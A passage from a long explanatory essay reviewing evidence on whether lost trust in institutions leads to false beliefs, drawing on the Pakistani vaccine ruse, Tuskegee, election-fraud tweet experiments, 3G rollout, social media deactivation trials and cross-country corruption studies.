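In 2011 the CIA wanted proof that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from the children inside. The health workers he hired didn't know the real purpose, and Pakistan's health authorities hadn't agreed to the campaign. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* reported the ruse on 11 July.

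The Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist militant movement, had been trying to discredit vaccines since the early 2000s. One recurring rumour was that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, especially girls. The Taliban intensified their campaign after the report. A religious edict in June 2012 warned that polio workers "could also be spies" and cited Afridi.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated what happened to vaccination using a household survey of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so parents of children born after July 2011 made the decision knowing about the ruse, while parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided already. The study excluded children born in between. It compared how vaccination changed between the older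 and younger children in districts with different levels of sympathy for the Taliban, measured by the vote share of a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election.

For each extra standard deviation of Islamist support, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points more, or about 14% of the average rate of 42%. The corresponding falls for measles and for DPT, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, were both 5.4 points.

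The study's best-known figure, a fall in vaccination rates of 23% to 39% depending on the vaccine, comes from the same estimates. It is the extra fall in a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support compared with one at the 10th. The percentages are shares of the average vaccination rate, not percentage points. For polio, the implied extra fall is about 11 points. The figure doesn't describe Pakistan as a whole, because the calculation excludes any fall common to all districts.

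Several checks support the design. Among children whose parents had made their vaccination decisions before the news, vaccination rates showed no sign of diverging between districts with more and less Islamist support. Official records show that vaccination drives did not become rarer or smaller in the more Islamist districts, so the fall probably came from parents' decisions, not a shortage of vaccinators. Parents in those districts also became less likely to take sick children to formal doctors. Taliban attacks on vaccinators began in July 2012, when the sample ends, and the data exclude the tribal areas with the worst violence.

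The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimated fall was 9% to 13% per SD in an earlier version of the study (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann 2017, revised 2018) and 12% to 20% in the later version. A second household survey showed similar results for polio and DPT but almost no effect for measles.

The researchers counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card, because parents' memories are unreliable. By this measure, fewer than half of children had received a first polio dose, yet only 3.6% of parents said their child had gone without the vaccine, and that share was even lower in the later survey. Parents may have been hiding refusals. The share of families with a card did not change, which suggests that the fall in vaccination was not just a change in record-keeping.

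### A true story, a false one and an old rumour

It is harder to tell from the Pakistani case whether distrust causes false belief. The report about the CIA was true, but the Taliban's campaign was mostly false and built on rumours that had circulated for years. Islamist support also measures both how much of the campaign parents probably heard and how readily they believed it.

In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination at each age was much the same before and after the report, although people there could read about the ruse too. Vaccination also fell more where more people relied on religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources for news, and less where they used the mainstream media, which had covered the ruse well. The true story alone therefore seems to have put off few parents. The old rumours alone were not widening the gap between districts before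 July 2011, though they may have helped to create it. Most likely both were needed, because the ruse made the propaganda convincing and the propaganda extended suspicion from spying to sterilisation. But the survey of news habits dates from 2013, by which time these events may have changed where people got their news.

Refusing vaccination also doesn't always reflect a false belief. A parent might refuse because she believes the false claim that the vaccine sterilises girls, because the vaccinator could be a spy, as had just happened in one campaign, or because she fears what Taliban supporters would do to her. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann tested the last explanation by adding the number of local clashes involving the Taliban to their model, and the estimate for Islamist support barely changed.

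The best evidence of false belief is that vaccination fell more among girls than boys: for each extra standard deviation of Islamist support, first polio doses fell by 7.3 points among girls and 4.5 among boys. We would expect this gap if parents believed the sterilisation rumour, but doubtful parents may also have been more willing to leave a daughter unvaccinated than a son. Even if the rumour explains the whole gap, the fall among boys was more than half as large as the fall among girls.

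The evidence on trust is also thin. The earlier version of the study compares polls from 2005 and 2013 and finds that trust in the civil service fell by 7.6 points more in provinces with high Islamist support, while trust in the army rose. The polls didn't ask about health services, and they located respondents only by province, of which Pakistan has four. Much else happened in those eight years besides the ruse, including military operations in the north-west.

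The parents had a reason to lose confidence in vaccinators, but the deception was the work of a foreign agency, and Pakistan's health service had done nothing wrong. The ruse gave parents grounds to expect that officials would deny a rumour about vaccination even if it were true. By Bayes' rule, this made the officials' denial of the false rumour weaker evidence against it.

### The Tuskegee syphilis study

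Tuskegee shows the effect a true revelation can have without an organised propaganda campaign. Between 1932 and 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 600 poor Black men in Alabama, roughly two-thirds of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease developed. The doctors let the men think they were being treated, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

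In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2016, journal version 2018), Alsan and Wanamaker looked at Americans aged 45 to 74 and asked whether the health of Black men worsened after 1972 relative to white men or Black women, and whether it worsened more for those living nearer to Tuskegee. Adding the comparison by distance to the usual two removes the effects of anything that affected all Black men in the country or everyone in a particular state.

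Black men living one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee had 1.29 fewer contacts with doctors a year than the trend among white men would predict, and 0.97 fewer than the trend among Black women would predict, a drop of 20% to 30%. Their death rates rose by about 3.5% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the revelation of the Tuskegee study cut Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the 3.9-year gap between Black and white men in 1980. The published version of their paper gives 1.5 years.

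Tuskegee produced a larger effect than 92% to 98% of the other places in the data when each was substituted for it in the analysis. The main weakness is that comparable records of doctors' visits begin in 1969, which leaves only three years of earlier data to check that the groups were moving in parallel. The groups also differed noticeably in 1969.

The evidence linking the Tuskegee exposé to distrust is weaker than the evidence linking it to health. Alsan and Wanamaker found more distrust of doctors among Black men who lived nearer to Tuskegee, but their data on trust come from a 1998 survey, 26 years after the exposé. Without earlier survey answers, nobody can tell whether distrust near Tuskegee rose after the exposé or had always been higher there, which would not be surprising in the segregated South. The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men’s health*, a blog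 post about the working paper, raised the same problem with the 1998 questions.

The study does not measure false beliefs. Someone who heard about Tuskegee and concluded that government doctors might deceive Black patients was right, but was harmed if he then avoided a doctor who would have treated his blood pressure honestly. The same distrust could also have led to false beliefs. Alsan and Wanamaker cite research on HIV-positive Black men in which 63% held a conspiracy belief, such as that the federal government had brought HIV into the Black population. Those who held such beliefs were less likely to take their medicine as prescribed. But that research is correlational and does not trace the beliefs to Tuskegee.

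### The scandals of May 2013

One study did measure an unfounded belief before and after a series of scandals. In January 2013 the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein and David Glick had Americans read a news article in which Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, accused the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) of manipulating unemployment figures for political reasons. The article also included a convincing rebuttal. The participants then said whether they thought the figures were "calculated as accurately as possible" or "politically manipulated".

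In May, the Obama administration was accused of hiding facts about the killing of Americans in Benghazi, seizing journalists' phone records and using the tax authority, the IRS, against conservative groups. Mentions of "political scandal" in American newspapers roughly tripled. Einstein and Glick repeated the experiment with new participants (*Cynicism, Conspiracies, and Contemporaneous Conditions Moderating Experimental Treatment Effects*, 2015). Nearly 50% of those who read Welch's accusation in May said that the figures were manipulated, up from about 30% in January.

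None of the scandals concerned unemployment figures, so the rise looks like distrust spreading from one part of government to another. Participants who read no article also had less confidence in the institutions on the researchers' list, including local schools and police, although the falls were modest and some could be due to chance. Einstein and Glick call this a "vicious cycle" because their January experiment had found that reading the conspiracy claim lowered trust in government. *Scandals, Conspiracies and the Vicious Cycle of Cynicism* (2013), an earlier draft, reports that several of the January effects were weaker in May. Einstein and Glick had predicted that the claim would lower trust less once the scandals had already lowered it.

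Einstein and Glick randomly assigned who read the article about the BLS, but not who read about the scandals. Their study is therefore not an experiment on the effect of scandals, though people sometimes describe it as one. The jump from 30% to nearly 50% compares two groups recruited four months apart, in January and May, from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Einstein and Glick adjusted for party, age, political knowledge and racial resentment, but they had no comparison group of Americans whom the scandals had not reached, so they could not separate the effect of the scandals from whatever else changed between those months.

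The question is also an awkward test of false belief, because respondents could only say that the data were "always" calculated as accurately as possible or that they were politically manipulated. Someone who had just read that tax officials were singling out conservative groups might have chosen the second answer to express a general view of the government, without having any opinion about unemployment statistics. Even so, a gap of nearly 20 points on an unrelated claim is large, and its direction fits the argument that distrust comes first.

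The scandals were partly true and partly false. By August 2013 there was evidence that the IRS had also picked out liberal groups, which weakened the accusation of bias. Einstein and Glick say this matters little for their design, which depended on how the press presented the story in May. It matters more for the question of whether distrust or misinformation came first, because some of the distrust that made people ready to doubt the unemployment figures may have come from misleading coverage.

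### Winning and losing elections

Trust can also swing without any scandal. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked voters after the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections whether the elections had been run and administered well. These are the shares who said yes:

| Voters | 2020 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 21% | 93% | +72 points |
| Biden voters (2020), Harris voters (2024) | 94% | 84% | −10 points |

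Much of the swing among Trump's supporters came within weeks. In Pew's survey of October 2024, 57% of them expected the election to be run well. The thousands of local officials who organise American elections can't have become much more competent between October and November, but by then Trump had won.

The table has the same four cells as the invented one, and subtracting the changes gives 82 points. That number is not the effect of winning, because one side went from losing to winning while the other went from winning to losing, so neither can serve as the comparison group. Comparing the two losing sides is more informative. Only 21% of Trump's voters in 2020 thought the election had been run well, compared with 84% of Harris's voters in 2024. Trump had told his voters that the election was stolen, whereas Harris conceded. The two electorates differ in other ways, and Republicans may have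 been more suspicious to begin with, but the disappointment of losing can't easily explain a gap of 63 points. The gap fits the account in which a party leader changes trust and belief together.

These polls are therefore weak evidence on whether distrust produces belief in fraud. Someone who thinks the count was rigged can hardly say that the election was run well, so the two answers partly express one opinion. A better test is whether an old false belief fades once trust returns. Belief that Biden's victory was illegitimate did not fade on its own. In a December 2023 poll by *The Washington Post* and the University of Maryland, 31% of Republicans said that he had been legitimately elected, down from 39% two years earlier. Trump's supporters could since have become confident in American elections and still believe that the 2020 election was stolen, because they can hold both views by believing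 that "our side won despite the cheating".

Losing trust in a health agency does not seem to be enough to make people believe vaccine myths. In KFF's polls, Democrats' trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell in early 2026, yet later that year Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to be unsure about such myths. They distrusted the agency because they thought it had moved away from the scientific evidence, so their distrust gave them no reason to doubt the vaccines. This suggests that distrust leads people towards a falsehood mainly when the institution they distrust is the one denying it.

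### Can regained trust undo the damage?

If lost trust leads to false belief, an institution should be able to reduce false belief by improving its conduct. But researchers do not seem to have documented a case in which an institution's conduct improved and false belief then fell. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann write that whether trust can be regained remains an open question, and their evidence on it is only suggestive.

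In Pakistan, vaccination fell less among children born after mid-2012 than among those born in the year after the report. From about that time, vaccinators worked with local religious leaders and carried books and phone videos of religious rulings that vaccines are safe and permitted. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think this may explain the partial recovery. But the effect of the news may also have faded over that year, and they have no districts without the outreach for comparison.

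A reform by the institution at fault did not cause the recovery. The White House announced only in May 2014, after the survey that recorded the recovery, that the CIA would stop using vaccination programmes as cover. If the outreach worked, it was because parents already trusted their clerics. Jana's ministry could similarly ask her family doctor to talk to her about the MMR vaccine, which might change her mind about autism without changing her opinion of the ministry.

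Other evidence on recovery is mixed. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite an experiment by Acemoglu and colleagues in which people trusted state services more after hearing good news about how well the state worked. They also cite research by Lowes and Montero showing that French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in central Africa affected the use of medicine for generations. Neither study measures false belief. Einstein and Glick's comparison stops in May 2013, so it can't show whether suspicion of the unemployment figures subsided once the scandals left the news.

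## What happens when false content is added or taken away

Researchers can control exposure to false content more easily than exposure to a scandal, which reaches most of a country at once and leaves few unaffected people for comparison. They can show a false story to randomly chosen people, or pay randomly chosen users to stay off Facebook.

These trials directly change only what people see, so researchers still have to measure belief and trust separately.

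### Fraud claims after an election

After the 2018 US midterm elections, Trump and several other Republican politicians alleged voter fraud without evidence while officials were still counting votes. A few weeks later, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues used the politicians' real tweets in an experiment with 4,283 American adults, reported in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021). One group saw four of the tweets, another saw eight, and a third saw four plus four tweets from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and *The New York Times* correcting the claims. The comparison group saw tweets unrelated to politics. Everyone then answered seven questions about elections, such as how confident they were that officials had counted the ballots fairly.

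The table shows how far confidence in elections fell, in SD, relative to the comparison group.

| Tweets shown | All participants | Republicans | People who approved of Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four alleging fraud | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Eight alleging fraud | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Four alleging fraud and four corrections | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.19 |

The fraud tweets had no statistically detectable effect among Democrats. The loss of confidence was also largely limited to what the tweets had questioned. Confidence that ballots were secure from tampering, which the tweets had not questioned, did not fall, and neither did support for democracy as a system of government. As with Pew's question about how well elections were run, part of the loss of "confidence" is belief in the fraud claim itself.

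Outside the experiment, fraud claims have not always had this effect. Trump alleged fraud repeatedly before the 2016 election, but Berlinski and colleagues cite a panel study in which his voters' confidence in elections did not measurably change during the campaign, while Democrats' confidence rose. After he won, his supporters' confidence rose too.

### Conspiracy theories and false posts

Conspiracy theories can lower trust in institutions more generally. In *Conspiracy Theories and Their Societal Effects During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Pummerer, Böhm and colleagues found that people confronted with a conspiracy theory about the virus trusted institutions less, supported government rules less and did less physical distancing. Only one of their three studies was an experiment, so the causal finding rests on fewer than the 1,213 people who took part across all three. In Einstein and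 Glick's January 2013 experiment, an accusation about unemployment figures also lowered trust in government.

How long the loss lasts is much less clear, because researchers often ask about trust right after showing the content. Invernizzi and Mohamed, in *Trust Nobody*, cite an experiment by Kim and Cao (2016) as evidence that conspiracy theories lower trust in government. Kim and Cao showed people a video about the moon landing and found that the effect was still present two weeks later. A passing mood is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the loss could have faded within a month or lasted for years.

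Other false posts change beliefs but not trust. In an experiment reported in *(Media Attention to) Misinformation can Undermine Trust in Scientists*, 1,670 Americans saw mock social media posts. Misinformation increased their false beliefs but did not lower their trust in the media, professors or scientists. In a second study, the researchers matched the tracked browsing of 804 Americans with repeated surveys. Visits to untrustworthy sites did not affect people's false beliefs, but they did predict less trust in scientists.

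Seeing a lot of dubious content could explain the second result, since it can make people wary without persuading them. But people who are already losing faith in scientists may also start visiting such sites, and Ognyanova and colleagues' browsing data have the same limitation. The experiment avoids that problem, so it is better evidence of the effect of a few posts. Trust fell in the fraud experiment but not in this one, possibly because the fraud tweets accused the institution that the survey then asked about.

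### Who believes the false posts

In *Not who you think?*, Anspach and Carlson (2022) showed 1,079 Americans a mock Facebook feed of six posts in September 2020. One version contained only true political news and entertainment. The other replaced two of the true posts with false ones claiming that European Union bankers were bribing state officials to change vote tallies. Participants then answered two questions about threats to the coming election, and the researchers counted the misinformed answers.

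People with less trust in the mainstream media gave more misinformed answers if they saw the false posts, but trust made no difference among people who saw only true posts. This resembles the match and oxygen in Tay and colleagues' fire example, since distrust was linked to misinformed answers only when there was a false story to believe. Anspach and Carlson randomised which posts people saw but not how much they trusted the media, so some other trait of distrustful people could explain the difference. Trust was also the only one of the six characteristics they tested that changed the effect of the false posts in the way earlier research had predicted.

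By contrast, people who trusted the government more gave more misinformed answers, whether or not they had seen the false posts. Trump was president at the time, and Republicans trusted the government more than others did. The correct answer to one question was that Russia posed the greatest threat to the election, which some Trump supporters may have been reluctant to say.

The false posts also had more effect on older people and on those who were better at finding and evaluating information. Both groups gave fewer misinformed answers when they saw only true posts, so the false posts could mislead more of them. Younger people and those with weaker information skills often answered wrongly even when they saw no false posts. Some of them were probably guessing, so surveys of false belief are likely to count people who have not been misled by any false content.

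Anspach and Carlson asked about trust only before showing the feed, so their experiment can't show whether the false posts lowered it.

### News about misinformation

Most people hear much more about misinformation than they see of it. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (Thorson, 2024) cites an estimate that fake news makes up 0.15% of Americans' daily media exposure. In a 2018 Gallup survey, however, Americans guessed that misinformation made up 39% of the news on television, in newspapers and on the radio, and 65% of the news on social media.

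In Thorson's experiments, news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more. Most of the 800 or more articles that Thorson analysed blamed social media for misinformation, and readers came to put a higher value on traditional journalistic standards, such as checking sources. The coverage had no measurable effect on political trust.

In the experiment with 1,670 Americans, news coverage of misinformation increased false beliefs, as the misinformation itself did, but again did not lower trust. In the tracking data, people who saw more of this coverage trusted scientists less, although this link has the same self-selection problem as the link with untrustworthy sites.

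### Adding a channel

When mobile internet arrives in a region, people gain access to true and false criticism of their government at once. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) studied the spread of third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. They combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with data on 3G coverage in 2,232 regions, and compared how opinion changed in regions where coverage grew at different times.

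In the average region, 39% of people gained access to 3G over the decade. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this lowered the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from an average of 77%. If the effect is proportional to coverage, going from no 3G to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6.4 points (2.5 ÷ 0.39).

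Several checks suggest that mobile internet caused the fall in approval. Approval did not start to drop before 3G networks arrived. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but little else, were if anything associated with higher approval. Confidence in the local police did not change, which is what one would expect if 3G works through information, because people can see for themselves what the police do.

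The researchers also used lightning as a natural experiment. Lightning damages mobile equipment, so networks spread more slowly where it strikes often, especially in poorer countries, and it has no obvious connection with how people feel about their government. In poorer countries, this method gave an effect about 2.5 times as large as the simpler comparison did. The researchers suggest that people in regions where lightning delays construction may be less well informed to begin with, so news on a phone changes more minds there.

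#### How much of the fall came from true news?

Guriev and colleagues do not estimate how much of the fall came from true news and how much from false news, and they write that they lack the data to test the role of false news systematically. They do have good evidence that some of the fall came from true news. After real corruption incidents, the belief that the government was corrupt grew more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. The same happened after the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies.

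In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. People can invent scandals about honest governments too, so if false stories had caused most of the fall in approval elsewhere, approval should have fallen somewhat in these countries too. The rise suggests that what people learned from their phones depended on how their governments actually behaved.

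A false story about a corrupt minister is also easier to believe in a country that has had many corrupt ministers, which weakens this argument. False stories, like true ones, could therefore do most of their damage in corrupt countries. The effect of 3G also appeared only where governments did not censor the internet. But censors remove both true and false criticism, so this doesn't show which kind caused the effect.

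The sizes of the two changes allow a rough guess at how much of the lost confidence came from real scandals. If everyone who newly thought the government corrupt had learned of a real scandal and lost confidence in the government as a result, that would explain 1.4 of the 2.5 points, or a little over half. The share could be higher, because people who already thought their government corrupt may have learned that it was worse than they believed. It could also be lower, because some of the new suspicion may have come from invented scandals.

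In an average European region, the growth in 3G coverage over the decade cut the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. News of corruption should help any opposition party, so Guriev and colleagues conclude that information alone can't fully explain the pattern. They describe how Jair Bolsonaro's campaign spread false stories through WhatsApp in Brazil's 2018 election, but one example isn't enough to establish how common such campaigns were.

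### Staying off Facebook and WhatsApp

For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the US presidential election. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The trial therefore measures the effect of about five more weeks away.

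Leaving either platform had no significant effect on how legitimate people thought the election was. This was measured with six statements, including that elections are free of fraud and of foreign influence, and the estimates rule out a change of more than 0.04 SD in either direction. Answers to the statement about fraud did not change either, and still had not changed in December, when Trump's supporters were campaigning to overturn the result. People who left Facebook trusted political information there slightly less, by 0.04 SD, and people who left Instagram trusted Instagram less, but trust in other news sources did not change.

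People who left Facebook became slightly better (0.042 SD) at telling true statements from misinformation, but the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They became less likely to believe three false claims, including that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. Their knowledge of real news fell by about 0.10 SD, presumably because Facebook had been showing them some of it. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a trial during the 2022 French presidential election, also found that people who left learned less of the news.

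The American trial is therefore strong evidence that five extra weeks on Facebook did not noticeably reduce confidence in the election. It gives little evidence about whether correcting false beliefs would raise trust, because beliefs barely changed. In the loop model with a = 0.1, a 0.042 SD improvement in belief would raise trust by about 0.004 SD, a tenth of the smallest change the trial could detect.

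The participants were also unusual. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the study, and only 19,857 ended up in the main sample. People who will give up Facebook for $150 may be the ones who care about it least.

#### WhatsApp in Brazil, India and South Africa

In much of the world, false stories travel through private messages. For *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025), Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues ran a trial with more than 700 WhatsApp users in the three weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They asked some participants to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio, and not to open any such files. Most misinformation on WhatsApp circulates in these formats.

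This group remembered fewer of the false rumours that had circulated before the election, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. People often claim to remember headlines that researchers have invented, but they should do so about equally in both groups, so false memories are unlikely to explain the difference. The group also remembered fewer true headlines, though that difference was smaller. On average, its members were no better at judging which stories were true. Polarisation and well-being did not change, and the researchers did not measure trust in institutions.

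The average effect on belief combines two opposite results. People who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, as one would expect if false content had been misleading them. People who rarely got political news there became worse at it. They had been seeing few rumours there, and they may have missed news that would have helped them.

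In *Deactivation Experiments*, Ventura and Tucker (2025) describe the Brazilian study as too small to detect some effects. They present a larger study that they ran with other researchers before the 2024 elections in Brazil, India and South Africa. It began with 2,426 people and lasted four weeks. According to *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, some participants avoided images, video and audio, while others limited WhatsApp to 10 minutes a day. Both groups saw less misinformation and less uncivil political discussion, but also kept up less well with political news. Their beliefs did not become more accurate and their political attitudes did not change, although they reported feeling better.

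#### Smaller changes to what people see

Trials that change part of a feed give similar results. Allcott, Gentzkow and Levy removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election, and found no detectable effect on the election's perceived legitimacy. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable change in belief in false claims. Neither trial targeted false content. They may have changed how much of it users saw, but most of the material they removed could have been accurate.

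In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) instead followed Americans' ordinary social media use. They tracked the devices of 624 people around the 2020 election and 1,010 during the pandemic, and repeatedly asked them to judge claims that had recently been popular online. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgement, participants averaged about 0.75. More time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with worse judgement. However, time on a platform is a crude measure of exposure to false content, because an hour of cooking videos counts the same as an hour of vaccine rumours.

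### Why survey experiments may overstate the effect

Survey experiments show false content to everyone in a group, including people who would never have come across it, and usually measure the effect immediately, before the memory fades or anyone hears the other side. Anspach and Carlson let people choose which posts to open, and only 150 of the 540 who saw the false posts clicked on one. Among those who did, 43% later gave the false answer about bribery, compared with 17% of those who didn't. The people who clicked may already have been more inclined to believe the story, so the others might not have responded the same way if they had been made to read the article.

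Suppose that seeing four tweets alleging election fraud lowers a viewer's confidence in elections by 0.15 SD, and that this loss halves each week. After four weeks, about 0.01 SD is left. If only one voter in ten would ordinarily see such tweets, the average loss among all voters is 0.015 SD on the first day.

Survey experiments can also understate the effect. The comparison group in the fraud experiment had already lived through weeks of real fraud claims, so the experiment measured only the effect of a few more tweets. Heavy readers may see such claims every week. If each week's claims lowered their trust by another 0.15 SD and half of the loss faded before the next week's, the total loss would build up to about 0.30 SD. But eight tweets lowered the average participant's trust little more than four did, so repeated claims probably have less and less effect, except perhaps on people who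 already approve of the politicians making them.

### Why a few weeks away may understate it

Trials in which people leave a platform have a different problem, because old damage may not heal in a few weeks. Let E be the loss of trust that years of use have built up, and h the number of weeks that half of it takes to fade once someone stops. After five weeks away, the difference between people who left and people who stayed is

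D = E × (1 − 0.5^(5/h))

The estimates of Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues rule out a D above about 0.04 SD. The largest E consistent with that limit depends heavily on how quickly the loss fades.

| Time for half the loss to fade | Share of the loss gone after five weeks | Largest built-up loss the trial could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 97% | 0.04 SD |
| 4 weeks | 58% | 0.07 SD |
| 6 months | 12% | 0.32 SD |
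| 1 year | 6% | 0.62 SD |

If Facebook's effects on trust fade within weeks, the trial would have picked up nearly all of them, and they must be tiny. Facebook can therefore have done serious damage to trust in elections only if the damage lasts. Kim and Cao's finding that an effect remained after two weeks fits either possibility. But if the damage does last, taking down false posts would raise trust very slowly, because most of the loss would remain months later.

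A person who leaves Facebook on their own still lives among people who use it. Friends repeat what they have read there, and television covered Trump's fraud claims at length. If a whole country left Facebook, politicians and news outlets might change what they say, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in any trial of individuals. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

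### Adding reliable news

Researchers can also change what people see by adding accurate news. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) describes a trial with 3,395 people in France and Germany. For two weeks, one group followed two established news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp, while the other followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. Participants used their phones as they normally would and could ignore the posts.

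Trust in the news rose 0.13 points more on a six-point scale (about 0.13 SD) among people who followed the news accounts. This gain, measured up to two weeks after people saw the posts, was almost as large as the loss that four fraud tweets caused in the whole American sample. The news group also came to believe more true stories but no fewer false ones, which made them slightly better at telling the two apart.

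So the gain in trust did not depend on removing or correcting anything. The researchers suggest that participants had underestimated the quality of the news and changed their minds once they saw more of it. The equivalent for Jana would be trusting the ministry more after reading its actual reports on vaccine safety. The researchers chose nonpartisan outlets that were already widely trusted, so the result may not apply to outlets that deserve less trust.

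In a Brazilian trial in late 2024, Mont’Alverne, Rossini and Kalogeropoulos asked 601 people to subscribe on WhatsApp to a regional news channel or a fact-checking channel run by Globo, the largest media group in Latin America. Participants became less tired of the news, but their trust in the media and their belief in misinformation did not change (*Do WhatsApp news channels help users navigate the information environment?*, 2026).

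The two results may not conflict. A simple comparison of two groups of 300 people would reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 SD or larger, so the Brazilian study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in France and Germany. Brazilians may also have learned little from Globo's channels about a company they already knew well.

### Correcting false beliefs

The fraud experiment tested whether correcting a false claim restores the trust of people who have already seen it. Participants who saw fact-check tweets as well as the fraud claims lost 0.09 SD of confidence in elections, compared with 0.15 SD for those who saw only the fraud claims. The difference of 0.055 SD was too small to distinguish from chance, and Berlinski and colleagues concluded that fact-checking did not measurably restore confidence.

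This result leaves open the possibility that corrections work. With about 1,070 people in each group, chance could easily shift the difference by 0.085 SD either way. The true effect could be anywhere from a slight loss to a gain of 0.14 SD, and a gain that large would undo nearly all of the damage. Among Republicans, however, the estimated gain was only 0.008 SD, so the people most affected by the fraud claims seem to have benefited least from the corrections.

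Distrust of whoever issues the correction might explain this. A Republican who sees *The New York Times* as an opponent may assume that it would deny fraud either way, so its correction is no better evidence than the ministry's denial is to a distrustful reader. A denial from a Republican official should be stronger evidence, because the official has more to lose by denying a claim that helps the party. Berlinski and colleagues suggest testing corrections from such officials, but warn that party members may turn against the officials as disloyal. The researchers found little sign that people's prior trust in the media changed the effect of the fraud claims, but their study could have detected only large differences.

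Conversations with AI chatbots have been more successful at changing beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that answered their specific arguments. The German broadcaster DW reports that most of the changes in belief lasted at least two months, the full length of the follow-up. Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* describes a later study in which the conversations worked as well when participants thought they were talking to a person. They also worked when the researchers presented the exchange as adversarial, which gave participants reason to doubt the chatbot's neutrality. Costello concludes that "people are changing their minds in response to information" and not mainly because they trust AI.

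This is a problem for the strongest version of the view that distrust comes first, which holds that people who distrust official sources can't accept a correction until they regain that trust. Whether a bare denial persuades a reader depends on her opinion of the ministry, but a detailed answer to her objections gives her something to check and think through. Jana might give up the autism claim after such a conversation and still believe, correctly, that the ministry overpaid for masks.

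A trial would need to be very large to show whether her trust in the ministry would also rise. If a chatbot lowered false belief by 0.3 SD, and trust rose by 0.1 SD for each 1 SD drop in false belief (a = 0.1), the total rise in trust would be only 0.03 SD.

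## What comparisons across countries and decades show

Comparisons between countries, or within one country over decades, can detect slow or society-wide effects that trials of a few weeks miss. But they control for other factors less well than trials do, because countries differ in many ways at once and their governments are not randomly assigned.

### Corruption and conspiracy belief

The most consistent finding from these comparisons is that people in more corrupt countries believe more conspiracy theories. *There are higher levels of conspiracy beliefs in more corrupt countries* (Alper, 2023) found this pattern in four data sets, each covering 21 to 25 countries and between 4,935 and 24,424 people. The pattern held when Alper pooled the four results and adjusted for other differences between the countries. *Public sector corruption is fertile ground for conspiracy beliefs* (Cordonier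 and Cafiero, 2024) found it again in new data from 26 countries, after accounting for democracy, press freedom, unemployment, homicide, inequality and human development.

Cordonier and Cafiero suggest that corruption makes conspiracy theories less implausible to the public. On this reading, the institutions' own conduct comes first, then distrust, then false belief.

Some of the suspicion in corrupt countries is also accurate, which makes it a poor measure of false belief. Siemiątkowski, Gkinopoulos and Bilewicz (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Free from conspiracies*. They had asked people in 36 countries whether the authorities' official version of events "very often hides the truth", which is probably true in some of those countries. They therefore used a second survey of 44,458 people in 52 countries, whose questions about COVID-19 plots did not mention the government. People in less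 free countries again believed more in the plots, so accurate suspicion of governments is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

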